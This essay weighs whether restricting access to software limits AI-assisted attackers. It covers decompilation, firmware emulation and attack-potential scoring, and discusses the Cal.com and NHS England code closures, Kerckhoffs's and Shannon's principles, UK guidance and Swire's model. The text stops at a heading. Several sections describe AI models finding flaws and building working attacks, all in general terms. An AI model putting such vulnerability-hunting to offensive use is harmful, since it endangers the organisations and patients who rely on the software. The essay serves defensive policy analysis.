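# Can restricting access to software limit what AI attackers can do?

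## Kinds of restricted access and what an attacker needs from a program

Software companies restrict access to their programs by keeping the source code private, selling only to approved customers, shipping the program inside a device that nobody else makes, or running it on their own servers and letting customers use it over a network. Their motives are usually commercial, but some organisations now also give a security reason. AI models can read code and find flaws in it, and an attacker who cannot obtain a program cannot use a model to analyse it. Some people who have examined this reasoning expect closing software to give real protection, some expect almost none, and some value it mainly as a way to gain time. Restricted access here means restricted access to the program under attack. Limiting who may use a capable AI model is a different policy and does not change how open that program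 is.

Suppose a company sells clinics a booking system with two parts. One is a server program that stores appointments and that patients use through a web page. The other is a door controller, a small box on the wall that unlocks the consulting room for a patient with an appointment. The company could publish the whole design, ship the product without its source code, or keep the server on its own premises and rent out access to it. Each choice leaves an attacker with something different to work on.

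### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code in a language people can read. A compiler translates that code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Most customers of commercial software receive only the binary.

Compiling a program discards much of the information in its source code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 405 studies of the reverse process, reports that function names, variable names, comments and much of the information about types (whether a value is a date, a price or a patient record) disappear or survive only in part. Loops and if-then rules become jumps between addresses, and a record with named fields becomes arithmetic on memory positions. The compiler then optimises the program by copying short functions into the places that use them, unrolling loops and reordering instructions,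 so the binary no longer follows the layout of the source. Comments are the first to go, because the compiler drops them when it parses the text, according to *DIRE* (2019), a paper on restoring lost names.

The source code of the booking system might contain a function named `may_enter`, with a comment explaining that patients may come in ten minutes early. The binary contains a function at some numeric address that loads two values from memory, subtracts 600 from one, compares the result with the other and jumps. The binary must contain the whole rule because it is all the processor runs, but a reader has to work out that 600 is a number of seconds and that it represents how early a patient may enter. If the programmer forgot to check that the appointment was for this clinic, that mistake is in the binary too.

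A decompiler is a tool that turns a binary back into approximate, readable code. According to *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ordinary decompilers split the machine code into instructions, translate those into an intermediate form, trace how data and control move through it, and print something resembling the programming language C. One of the best known, Ghidra, has been open source since 2019. The result is never the original text, since many different sources compile to the same binary. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), a programmer defined a type for a point, but the decompiler had no record of that type and produced two arrays of numbers. The memory layout does narrow down the possible types, but the binary keeps no trace of the names. Language models can now supply plausible names and tidier code, although Kohli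 and colleagues warn that the tidier code sometimes behaves differently from the binary.

### Levels of access

The table runs from the most open arrangement to the most closed.

| What the outsider has | What they can read | What they can run or observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Everything the programmers wrote | Any version they care to build, with extra checks added |
| Binary with symbols | Decompiled code with many original names | The real program, under their own inspection tools |
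| Stripped binary | Decompiled code with placeholder names, plus text messages | The same |
| Obfuscated or encrypted binary | Tangled code, or none until the program decrypts itself | The real program, which may resist inspection |
| Firmware without its device | Decompiled code, as with other binaries | Nothing, unless they can imitate the device |
| A running service only | Replies and public documentation | The operator's copy, by sending it requests |
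| Nothing at all | Public documentation, if any | Nothing |

In white-box testing, testers have the program's source code. They can trace a suspicious value from where it enters the program to where it does harm, guided by the programmers' comments and the original function and variable names.

Symbols are the names of functions and data that may accompany a binary. According to *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on decompiling with language models, the symbol table lists names and addresses, while separate debugging information links the machine code to lines of the original source. The program can run without either, so vendors commonly strip both. In the paper's example, the lost names include `deadlock_search` and `increment_cycle_stats`, which show what the code is for. *SK2Decompile* describes stripped binaries as considerably harder to reverse engineer (understand without the source).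 Kohli and colleagues tested language-model decompilers on 45,000 samples and found that stripping mainly hurts readability. The two findings are consistent because human readers rely heavily on names, while stripping leaves the program's logic unchanged. Messages such as "appointment not found" usually remain too, because the program has to display them.

Commercial software is usually at this level or the next one down. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes the typical product as stripped, optimised and sometimes obfuscated. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse, for instance by replacing one simple step with many roundabout ones. Encryption hides the stored file, but the processor can execute only decrypted instructions, so they have to exist in plain form somewhere while the program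 runs.

Firmware is the software built into a device. If the company posts updates for its door controller on a public web page, anyone can download the firmware without owning the device and decompile it like any other binary. Running it is harder because the firmware is written to work with a lock, a card reader and a memory chip holding the clinic's settings. Emulation, or rehosting, means running the firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device, so that an analyst can watch it work. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists the ways this can fail. The emulator may choose the wrong start-up program, or the network connections may have names the firmware is not set up to use. One missing stored setting can keep a service switched off even after the operating system has started. The paper's system, built from AI agents (models that use tools over many steps), got a web service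 running for about half of some 10,000 firmware images. In the smallest devices, the chip deals directly with attached components, so the emulator also has to imitate each of them. *FlexEmu* (2025) cites a count by Fasano and colleagues of more than 2,790 distinct components for microcontrollers based on the ARM Cortex design.

An attacker could buy a door controller, but units differ in what they let an attacker do. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a document for European security certification that was not yet legally binding when it appeared, grades them. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware and is useful only for studying how the device is built. A functional sample has the firmware but cannot take part in the real network, for example because it lacks valid cryptographic keys. A fully operational sample can take part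 in the real network. A controller bought from a reseller and never connected to a clinic would be a functional sample.

If the company keeps the server on its own machines, an outsider can only do black-box testing, which means testing a running system from the outside. They can send unusual requests to the booking page and study the replies, the error messages and the time each reply takes, but they cannot see which instructions produced a reply. An outsider with neither a copy of the software nor a connection to it has only manuals, brochures and whatever they know of similar products, so their first task is to get one or the other.

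This ordering is only approximate, because a restriction can stop an attacker from reading a program but not from running it, or the reverse. For example, unprotected door firmware that nobody can run may be far easier to read than an obfuscated desktop program that starts with a click.

### Where access matters in an attack

An attacker has to understand the program, find a flaw in it, confirm the flaw by running the program, and then make the attack reliable. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 specialists recreate a recent piece of work that had originally taken them from several hours to weeks. The specialists began with an overview of what the program did, which they used to choose parts to examine closely. They scanned those parts, formed hypotheses and tested them one at a time, repeating the scanning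 and testing until they had what they wanted. They mostly read code in the earlier phases and ran it in the last. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common this pattern is, but the pattern fits the division between reading and running in the table.

People read decompiled code slowly. Votipka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants took 39 minutes on average to answer standard questions about decompiled fragments of fewer than 150 lines. Stripping and obfuscation add work to the reading stage, which is also where a model that reads quickly saves the most work.

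To confirm a flaw, an attacker needs a proof of concept, an input or small program that shows the flaw is real, often by causing a crash. This can be harder than finding the flaw. On a set of Windows components, Lee and colleagues found that off-the-shelf coding agents identified most of the vulnerable functions but produced no working proof of concept for any of them. Making an attack reliable requires running the program even more, because clinics will have different versions of the booking system with different settings, and a crash on one test machine is not yet an attack that works at the first attempt on somebody else's.

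An attacker who has the door firmware but not its door controller can look for flaws but can't confirm them. A hosted server roughly reverses this. The attacker can test guesses on it but has no code to help form good ones. The people who run the server can also see the attempts.

Above all, a private copy removes that exposure. Someone with the booking server on their own computer can crash it ten thousand times without the company or any clinic knowing. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, notes that much of the work of developing an attack happens where the target organisation cannot see it, and that preventive controls do little about it. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual that evaluators use to certify products under an international security standard, similarly notes that long access to a system raises the chance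 of detection, but that some attacks need a great deal of effort off-line and only brief access at the end. On a hosted service, the failures happen on the operator's machines, where they can be noticed if the operator keeps records and somebody reads them.

### Three meanings of "bound"

A claim that restricted access "bounds" what attackers can do may mean that it sets a ceiling, a hard barrier that makes some attacks impossible for anyone who lacks a particular secret or object. It may instead mean that restricted access adds friction, so that attacks take more money, skill or equipment, or happen later.

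The Common Criteria manual illustrates the difference with a scoring system for the effort an attack requires. Evaluators add up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, opportunity to reach the product, and equipment. Design knowledge scores 0 if it is public, 3 if the developer shares it only under a non-disclosure agreement, 7 if it stays within particular teams, and 11 if only a few individuals have it. A total of up to 9 counts as a basic attack, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as beyond high. According to the manual, these values are not mathematically proven.

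A hypothetical attack on the booking server by an expert with ordinary equipment and a private copy might score as follows.

| Factor | The design is public | The attacker obtains the secret design | The attacker works the design out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Two weeks: 2 | Two weeks: 2 | Three months: 10 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Design knowledge | Public: 0 | Known to a few people: 11 | Public: 0 |
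| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8, basic | 19, moderate | 16, moderate |

Secrecy makes this attack harder by 8 points rather than 11, because the attacker can take the lower-scoring route. The manual acknowledges that the factors can substitute for one another. ENISA goes further and asks evaluators who count critical design information to explain why a combination of time and expertise could not replace it. ENISA also separates the effort of working out an attack from the effort of repeating it on another unit, and assumes that a different person repeats it from a written script. Information that the first attacker needed to devise the attack does not count again for the second, so by this method a secret design mainly hinders the first attacker.

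Common Criteria gives design knowledge a score of at most 11, so a secret design always counts as friction. Only the opportunity factor has an entry that rules out an attack regardless of the other scores. Evaluators use it when the attacker cannot reach the product for long enough or cannot get enough samples of it. The manual's example is an attack that needs two weeks against a key that changes every week.

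Delay is the least settled of the three. The three months in the last column slow the attacker and give the company time in which it might find and fix the flaw. An attacker with money can shorten that time by hiring more experts, and a capable AI model might shorten it without them. If the model cut three months to two weeks, the total would return to 8, the same as for a public design. Common Criteria allows for such changes by requiring evaluators who reuse a certified component to re-examine a known weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. Even the weekly key would not be a ceiling for an attacker who needed only three days. A ceiling that depends on a missing object, such as server code that exists only on the company's machines, can't be overcome by speed in the same way, but it lasts only until someone outside obtains a copy.

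## The case for closing software

In April 2026, two organisations that had published source code for years decided to restrict it, and both gave AI as the reason. Cal.com, which sells appointment-scheduling software, moved its main product to a proprietary licence. NHS England, which oversees the public health service in England, told its staff to make their code private. Together they made most of the argument that closing software protects the people who depend on it.

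### Cal.com closes its main product

Cal.com handles bookings for many kinds of business, much as the imagined system does for clinics, and it runs the server itself for most customers. Until April, anyone could read its code in a public repository, an online store of a program's files and their change history. The licence was the AGPL, which lets anyone use and change the code but requires those who offer a changed version over a network to share their changes.

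Bailey Pumfleet, the chief executive of Cal.com, announced on 14 April that the company was closing its source code. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason. He argued that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a great deal of time, and that people do not have the patience to check everything, whereas an AI model can work through an entire public codebase systematically. He compared open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". His example was a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, the core of an operating system with a reputation for security, which an AI model found and turned into working attacks within hours. This is good evidence that AI finds things human readers miss in public code, but it does not show how well the model would have done without the source.

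Pumfleet's other argument is that a vendor can't know when to stop looking for flaws. Several start-ups now sell AI tools that scan code for flaws, and each tool finds different ones. In a company video transcribed in *Open source in the agentic era* (2026), the speaker complains that general-purpose models also give different reviews of the same change to a program. A vendor can therefore fix everything one scanner finds and still not know what an attacker's scanner will find. Pumfleet called closing the code an imperfect solution and hoped to reopen it one day.

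Cal.com kept part of its code public by releasing a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it, including build closed products. The notice on GitHub's *elsh04/cal.com*, a copy of that release, recommends it strictly for personal, non-production use. Large customers that run the commercial edition on their own machines get it through a private repository, according to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source*. The commercial code therefore still exists outside Cal.com's own computers, and a copy could leak from any of those customers.

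Copies of the older public code also remain in circulation. Pumfleet wrote that the production code had diverged significantly from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that check who a user is and handle data. This only weakly supports closing the repository, because attackers either could not read the rewritten parts before April or can still read them in old copies. Closing is most useful for protecting code that Cal.com writes from now on.

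### Suspicion about Cal.com's motives

Many readers did not believe the stated reason. Commenters on Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* suspected that the company had used open source to build a following and wanted to stop giving the product away once it could sell it. One guessed that it feared competitors using AI to copy its features. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model*, an analysis for investors, also gives a commercial explanation. Businesses could previously run the full product for free, and hiding the most valuable parts gives them a reason to pay. Sacra compares the move with licence changes at the software companies Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis between 2021 and 2024, before Mythos-class AI could plausibly have been the reason.

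Some evidence does suggest that Cal.com closed its code for security reasons. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* harshly criticises the decision but does not attribute it to the usual business motive. It points out that companies that drop open source for money generally leave the code readable and forbid others to redistribute it. Cal.com hid the code, which is what a company worried about AI scanners would have to do. The MIT licence on Cal.diy is also an odd choice for a company whose main fear is imitation. Cal.com also had recent reason to worry about security. According to WhyOps, which criticises the closure, the firm Gecko Security reported in January that its AI tool had found flaws in Cal.com's hosted service that allowed complete account takeover.

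This evidence doesn't settle whether Cal.com closed its code for security or commercial reasons. The suspicion of a commercial motive rests on what Cal.com stood to gain and what other companies have done, while the defence rests on the company's word and the form the closure took. Both motives could easily be real. Pumfleet told the news site ZDNet, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company", which is both a security argument and a business argument. A company can also have a commercial reason for closing its code and still be right that closing makes it safer.

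### NHS England makes its code private by default

NHS England may have been moving away from open code before the AI model it later cited. In December 2025 it took down web pages on its open-source policy. It described this as routine tidying, but Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* reports that a source working with the organisation said the reasons were security and a lack of capacity to maintain the software.

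In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to use for defence. One of them, the non-profit Software Stewardship Lab, found flaws in open-source software used across the NHS and alerted NHS England. The health-service journal HSJ (2026) understood that this warning led to the new policy. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, the lab's director, said that the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect public services if someone exploited them. He also said that restricting access to the code, as the policy does, would not improve security.

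According to HSJ, the flaws are in commonly used software. If a flaw is in a component that someone else publishes, making NHS repositories private doesn't make that component any harder to read, though it may hide which NHS services use the component.

NHS England sent out its guidance, SDLC-8, on 29 April. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, all repositories had to be private by default from 11 May. Teams that wanted an exception had until 6 May to declare it, and the Engineering Board had to approve an "explicit and exceptional need". A spokesperson said that the restriction was temporary, while NHS England assessed the effect of rapid AI developments, and that it would still publish code where there was a clear need. A senior technologist there wrote that most code would come down "until we're on top of that risk", in a message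 leaked to Terence Eden. Eden, a former government technology adviser who calls the closure a gross overreaction, quotes the message in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026).

SDLC-8 argues that public repositories reveal design decisions, configuration details and context as well as flaws in individual programs, and it warns particularly about models that can take in code at scale and draw inferences from it. Eden counts thousands of NHS repositories. Hardly any human attacker would read them all to work out how the services fit together, but a model could. This is a stronger argument than the one about scanning a single program, because even a team that checks its own repository carefully can publish something that is harmless alone but helps an attacker when combined with another team's code.

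An organisation might close everything first and review it afterwards because reviewing thousands of repositories takes months, whereas it can make one private in a moment and reopen it later. Publication is much harder to undo. Saif Abed, a founding partner of the cybersecurity consultancy The AbedGraham Group, defended the policy on similar grounds, calling it "a sensible temporary step" in a rapidly changing situation. But he expected it to be followed by a published assessment of the threat that models like Mythos pose to the NHS, and by a funded strategy.

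By 17 May, estimates of how many repositories NHS England had closed ran from nearly 200 to more than 850, according to *Open by Default After AI*, a guest article published by the Open Source Security Foundation in September 2026. Independent researchers had already archived the code. The article criticises NHS England for closing repositories without publishing a threat model. UK government guidance of 14 May, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, recommends keeping public code open by default, but NHS England did not change its approach.

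*Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported on 23 November that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September. About a third of the organisations' repositories had gone since May, including code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Näder writes for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns against such closures. The count covers repositories missing from their old addresses and does not show why each one went. Even so, closures that NHS England introduced as temporary were still increasing after six months.

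### Whether others have followed

OpenSSF's article predicts that other managers who hear alarming briefings about AI will also close their code, but it names none who have. A volunteer's list of code that has vanished from UK government accounts offers little evidence of a wider trend. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) found that the list was mostly web pages, data analysis and some server code. It found no sign that AI was the reason for the removals, and departments delete old projects for many reasons.

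At least one UK department has opened code instead of closing it. In September the housing ministry published the code of the system it uses to manage data about its Homes for Ukraine scheme. *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* (Stevens, 2026) gives reuse and saving money as the main benefits, but allows that some code may have to stay private for security. So Cal.com and NHS England are prominent cases, but they do not yet amount to a broader movement to close software.

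### How the argument fits together

The argument starts from the claim that reading code takes little effort with AI. A scan of UK government code gives this some support. Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* that a researcher at the security firm ControlPlane used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two thirds of them. Using these ordinary commercial models required no special access. In one case, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working login credential in public view for 18 months. Leaked credentials are the easiest case for closure, though, because anyone who sees them can use them. The owner also has to cancel them whether or not the repository stays public, since someone may already have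 copied them.

Public code is also open to every attacker at once. Cal.com's other founder, Peer Richelsen, argued that open source had always relied on people to find and fix problems, and that AI now lets attackers exploit the same transparency. In an article summarised by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the usual period of agreed silence ends. A fix to public code can be such a clue, whereas a company that runs a closed service can fix the flaw on its own servers without showing anyone the change.

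After closing its code, a vendor can still use AI to search the source for flaws, while outsiders have only a binary or a running service to examine. The US cyber defence agency CISA already does this kind of search, using Mythos to audit government software, according to iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code*. If the vendor finds and repairs flaws faster than outsiders can find them, closing the code shifts the advantage to the defender.

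This also gives supporters an answer to the old warning against security through obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of a system's design or code to protect it. One Slashdot commenter argued that the warning is about locks, which should hold even when everyone knows how they work. Closing software instead hides mistakes that the vendor has not found yet. The vendor can replace a lock it knows is weak, but until it finds these mistakes and can fix them, it can at least avoid showing them to everyone.

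The benefit of closing a program's source depends on how much harder it makes flaws for attackers to find. In a made-up example, a program has 20 flaws, and each scan of its source has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of other scans. If the vendor runs five scans and fixes everything they find, about 6.6 flaws will remain (20 × 0.8⁵). Attackers who run 100 scans of the public source will almost certainly find all of those. If the vendor closes the source and this cuts the attackers' chance of finding each flaw to 1% per scan, their 100 scans will still find about 4.2 of the 6.6. If the chance falls to 0.1%, they will find about 0.6.

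So even a twentyfold handicap lets attackers who keep trying find most of the remaining flaws, while a two-hundredfold one protects the program fairly well. The vendor could also keep the code public and search harder, since twenty scans instead of five would leave about 0.2 flaws. But Pumfleet complained that the tools are inconsistent, and if some flaws show up only in particular tools, repeating the same scan will not find them. Another Slashdot commenter pointed out that a software company cannot afford to run every tool that attackers collectively use, and that an attacker needs only one flaw the company missed. Repairs also cost the company money, and a bad repair can create a new vulnerability.

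Each step depends on facts that researchers can check.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes reading code cheap | Scans of public code, and experiments on how well models find flaws in source |
| Closing the code stops attackers from reading it | Archived copies, leaks, and the record of licences and controlled sales |
| Outsiders then have much less to work with | Tests of AI on binaries, obfuscated programs and firmware, and attacks on hosted services |
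| The vendor finds and repairs flaws first | Comparisons between what vendors find alone and what outsiders report |
| The advantage lasts long enough to be useful | The history of secret designs, and how quickly outsiders reconstructed them |

Cal.com has the better position on the third row, since most of its customers use a hosted service and never receive a copy of the program. Huzaifa Ahmad, who runs the security company Hex Security and whom Cal.com quoted in support, estimates that open applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than closed ones. In the calculation above, a handicap of that size would not be enough.

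## The case against relying on closed software

Critics of the April closures draw on a more than 140-year-old rule about secret codes, which says that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. They also make newer arguments about what AI can do, but these hold for only some kinds of software.

### Secret keys and secret designs

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a linguist who wrote about ciphers for French army officers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) he listed six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share for an unlimited time. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the tables, code books and machines. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The other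 four are that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy.

His main reason was that many people would have to hold the secret. If a whole army carries the same code book, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every officer is loyal. A key is also easier to replace than a design. If a thief copies the cryptographic key from one clinic's door controller, the company that makes the controller can issue a new key the same day. But if the controller is secure only while its design is secret, and someone publishes the design, the company has to invent another and replace every controller it has installed.

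In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, an introduction to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people who cite Kerckhoffs's rule often forget the part about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs called replacing the key essential, though he doubted that armies would do so reliably during a long campaign.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher only had to stay unbroken for three or four hours, since most orders are out of date by then. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. An enemy who has worked out the key from one message can also immediately read every later message that uses it.

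The mathematician Claude Shannon formalized the rule in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, with one transformation Tᵢ for each key i. Encrypting a message M with key i produces the encrypted text E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole set of transformations and the probability of each, but not which one the sender chose. People usually shorten this assumption to "the enemy knows the system", which is known as Shannon's maxim.

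Shannon made this assumption because it makes the mathematics manageable, errs on the safe side, and is realistic in the long run, since a user must expect an opponent to discover the system eventually. He argued that it still works when a real codebreaker may not know which type of cipher is in use, because the type can count as part of the key. It is usually a small part. An attacker who has to allow for three types does roughly three times the work, whereas ten more binary digits in the key multiply the number of possible keys by 1,024. A system with only one transformation has no secrecy, since anyone who knows the system can reverse it.

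### Why a software flaw is not a key

The designer of a cipher decides which part has to stay secret, and the user can replace that part. The same is true of passwords and other credentials inside software, and the rule applies strictly to them. For example, Kobie reports that the Planning Inspectorate's leaked credential gave access to all its sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Cancelling the credential would end that access.

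An unknown flaw is different because the company can't replace something it hasn't found, as in the Slashdot commenter's distinction between locks and mistakes. Kerckhoffs and Shannon tell designers what to assume about their opponents, but not how much harder it is to find a mistake in a million lines of code without being able to read them. A company can also follow the rule completely, by building a program that would be safe to publish, and still keep the source private.

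So the slogan "no security through obscurity" overstates both authors' views if it means that hiding code never helps. But their warning about the long run applies to software. Every clinic's copy of the server contains the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it can use it against every clinic until the company writes a fix and the clinics install it. Writing and installing a fix takes more work than changing a key, but usually less than replacing a whole design.

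### Copies that already exist

Terence Eden argues that NHS England acted too late. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, he writes that a friend had already archived all of its repositories, and that anyone can look up the ones it has tried to hide. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets technology standards for UK departments, says more cautiously that people often keep duplicates of popular repositories or build their own versions from them, and that researchers or attackers may already have copied obscure ones too. This argument is hard to rebut for code that was public until the spring, because a capable attacker can probably still get it.

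However, archives don't contain code written after the closure, so an old copy becomes less useful as programmers replace what is in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that they rewrite 3% of the surviving old code every month. About 69% of it would still be in use after a year (0.97¹²), and about 33% after three years. Closing the code would give little protection in the first months and more the longer it lasted. This weakens the case for a temporary closure, which is how NHS England described its policy, as quoted by Digital Health News.

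Johannes Näder of the Free Software Foundation Europe extends the case to new code in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), arguing that publishing future software creates better conditions for scrutiny and security than locking it away. But his argument is about the value of outside reviewers, and it would hold even if nobody had copied any code. Critics could also reply that a new version often keeps much of the old one's structure, so an archived copy of the old version may help an attacker understand the new code.

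### Binaries and live services

A vendor that hides its source code may still ship the program. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects that AI tools will soon be good enough to find flaws in a shipped product without the source, but he lists how well they will do this as the first of several unknowns. He published the piece three weeks before the NHS guidance and does not discuss the closures.

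GDS says attackers can already find weaknesses without source code. They can probe a running service, analyse binaries and the outside components a program depends on, or feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks (fuzzing). If these methods work nearly as well as reading the source, a company that sells its program to thousands of customers gains little by hiding the code.

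Schneier's essay also offers some of the better support for keeping software closed. He expects attackers to concentrate on open-source software, including the open-source libraries inside commercial products, because flaws are easier to find in source code. He also predicts that programs an AI writes for one person or organisation will be less exposed to outsiders, who generally won't have any code to analyse. The same reasoning applies to a server program that never leaves its owner's machines, because attackers have no binary to decompile.

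The critics' best reply is that a public service has to accept input from strangers and often relies on open-source components. Outsiders therefore start with some knowledge of the service and a way to test their guesses. It is much less certain how much this helps them. Gecko Security's tool found flaws in Cal.com's hosted service, but this does not resolve the uncertainty because Cal.com's source was still public at the time.

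### Flaws that remain after closure

Making a repository private does not change the running program. Eden compares hiding code to papering over structural cracks. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz told HSJ that restricting access would not improve security. That is plainly right about flaws in components that other people publish, but too strong for code that NHS England wrote itself. A flaw does harm only when someone finds and uses it, and closing the code may make that less likely even though the flaw remains.

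Fixing a flaw still does more than closing the source code, because a fix also works against insiders, people with old copies and attackers who never needed the source. In Schneier's words, a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever", at least where customers install the patch.

UK departments have had some success at finding flaws before attackers do. According to *When AI leaves the lab*, a government case study, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons at which teams used frontier AI models to scan public government repositories. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them build their own tools, and developed whatever worked best each week. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government had found more than 400 vulnerabilities this way by mid-June. By December, a government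 AI trial across 18 departments had found more than 1,300, according to *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (iTnews, 2026). Departments could run the same scans on private code, so these results are better evidence for searching and repairing than for openness.

GDS also warns that a private repository can create a false sense of security and make fixing the underlying weakness seem less urgent. It adds that closing can become a "one-way door", and Eden similarly says that "nothing lasts longer than a temporary fix". A team that works in private gradually produces more that it would be unwilling to publish, so reopening takes more work each month.

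This is plausible, but neither GDS nor Eden gives figures comparing how quickly teams repair public and private code. The continuing NHS closures suggest that organisations are slow to reopen code, but they are not evidence of slow repairs. Much of this objection would not apply to a manager who closed a repository with a fixed reopening date and a deadline for each repair.

### The government guidance of May 2026

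GDS and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* about two weeks after NHS England sent out its instruction. The guidance is milder than Eden's description of it as "brutal" and an utter repudiation of the NHS position. It says that published source code can modestly reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage, especially where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. But it also says the advantage usually matters much less than whether the system has weaknesses and how fast its owner can repair them. Leaders therefore have to judge whether the extra help to attackers is large enough to justify abandoning openness.

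The guidance is to keep code open by default and to set a minimum standard for running any public system. Each repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan and a monitored address for security reports. Teams must keep passwords, keys and sensitive operational details, such as internal network addresses, out of the repository. They also need automatic checks for leaked secrets and outdated components, and agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws. If a team cannot meet the standard, its leaders should provide the staff or retire the system. ControlPlane's scan suggests that many public bodies do not meet the standard.

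A department may still close code where publication would create a specific and credible route to harm. It must write a short threat model setting out who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm would realistically follow. The exception must be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. Under NHS England's rule, a team instead has to justify publishing.

Suppose a public body ran the booking system and used a set of rules to spot people who book under false names to get prescriptions. In its threat model, the body could name those people as the attackers and explain that they could learn exactly what to avoid by reading the published rules. It could then close that one component for six months and leave the rest open. Such rules are more like Kerckhoffs's key than an unknown flaw is, because the owner knows the rules and can change them.

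The guidance only partly addresses NHS England's worry that a model could combine harmless details from thousands of repositories. Removing network addresses and security settings helps, but someone modelling threats to one component may miss what an attacker could infer from many. GDS also has limited power to enforce its view. According to OpenSSF's article, NHS England has considerable independence from central government on digital matters, and GDS standards are enforced inconsistently.

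Neglected systems pose a further difficulty. GDS accepts that publishing code helps attackers most where repairs are slow, yet it allows the exception only for systems that already meet the minimum standard. Read strictly, this rule stops a struggling team from closing its code while allowing a well-run team to do so. The restriction is sensible, because otherwise any department could hide neglect by making its repository private. But finding staff takes months, and a hospital cannot always switch off a service it depends on. The guidance does not cover how to protect the service during those months if its code is already public.

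## The case for secrecy as a way to buy time

Some people accept that attackers will eventually work out a hidden design, but think hiding it can still be worthwhile because secrecy delays an attack and makes it more expensive. The fullest account of when this works is *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) by Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy. He had set out the main conditions in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*.

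Swire wanted to reconcile the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with "loose lips sink ships," a slogan from American posters in the Second World War. He concluded that each suits different circumstances.

### When hiding helps

Swire's usual example is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who comes down the path at night may well fall in. But a trespasser who gets past the pit won't fall for it next time, and can tell friends where it is. According to Swire's draft, hiding a defence works better when:

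- attackers get few attempts, ideally only one;
- they learn little from each attempt;
- they cannot tell other attackers what they learned;
- the defender can change the defence between attempts.

All of these come down to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Swire's 2004 article calls this the "uniqueness" of the defence.

How much attackers learn depends on the defence. An attacker who sees another fall into a pit knows where the pit is, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Swire therefore thought secrecy suits surveillance, even on computer networks where secrecy does little for other defences.

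Changing a defence makes attackers' old knowledge of it useless. If a defender digs new pits at random every night, each morning's attackers know as little about where the pits are as the first attackers did. Swire suggested doing something similar with software by shipping a program in "five or fifty or five million separate versions", though he acknowledged that the variations might introduce new bugs.

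Disclosure can also help the defender. Swire's 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, as summarised by Cybersecurity Wiki, compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it improves the defence. Secrecy is the better choice when disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders very little.

### A military base and a mass-market program

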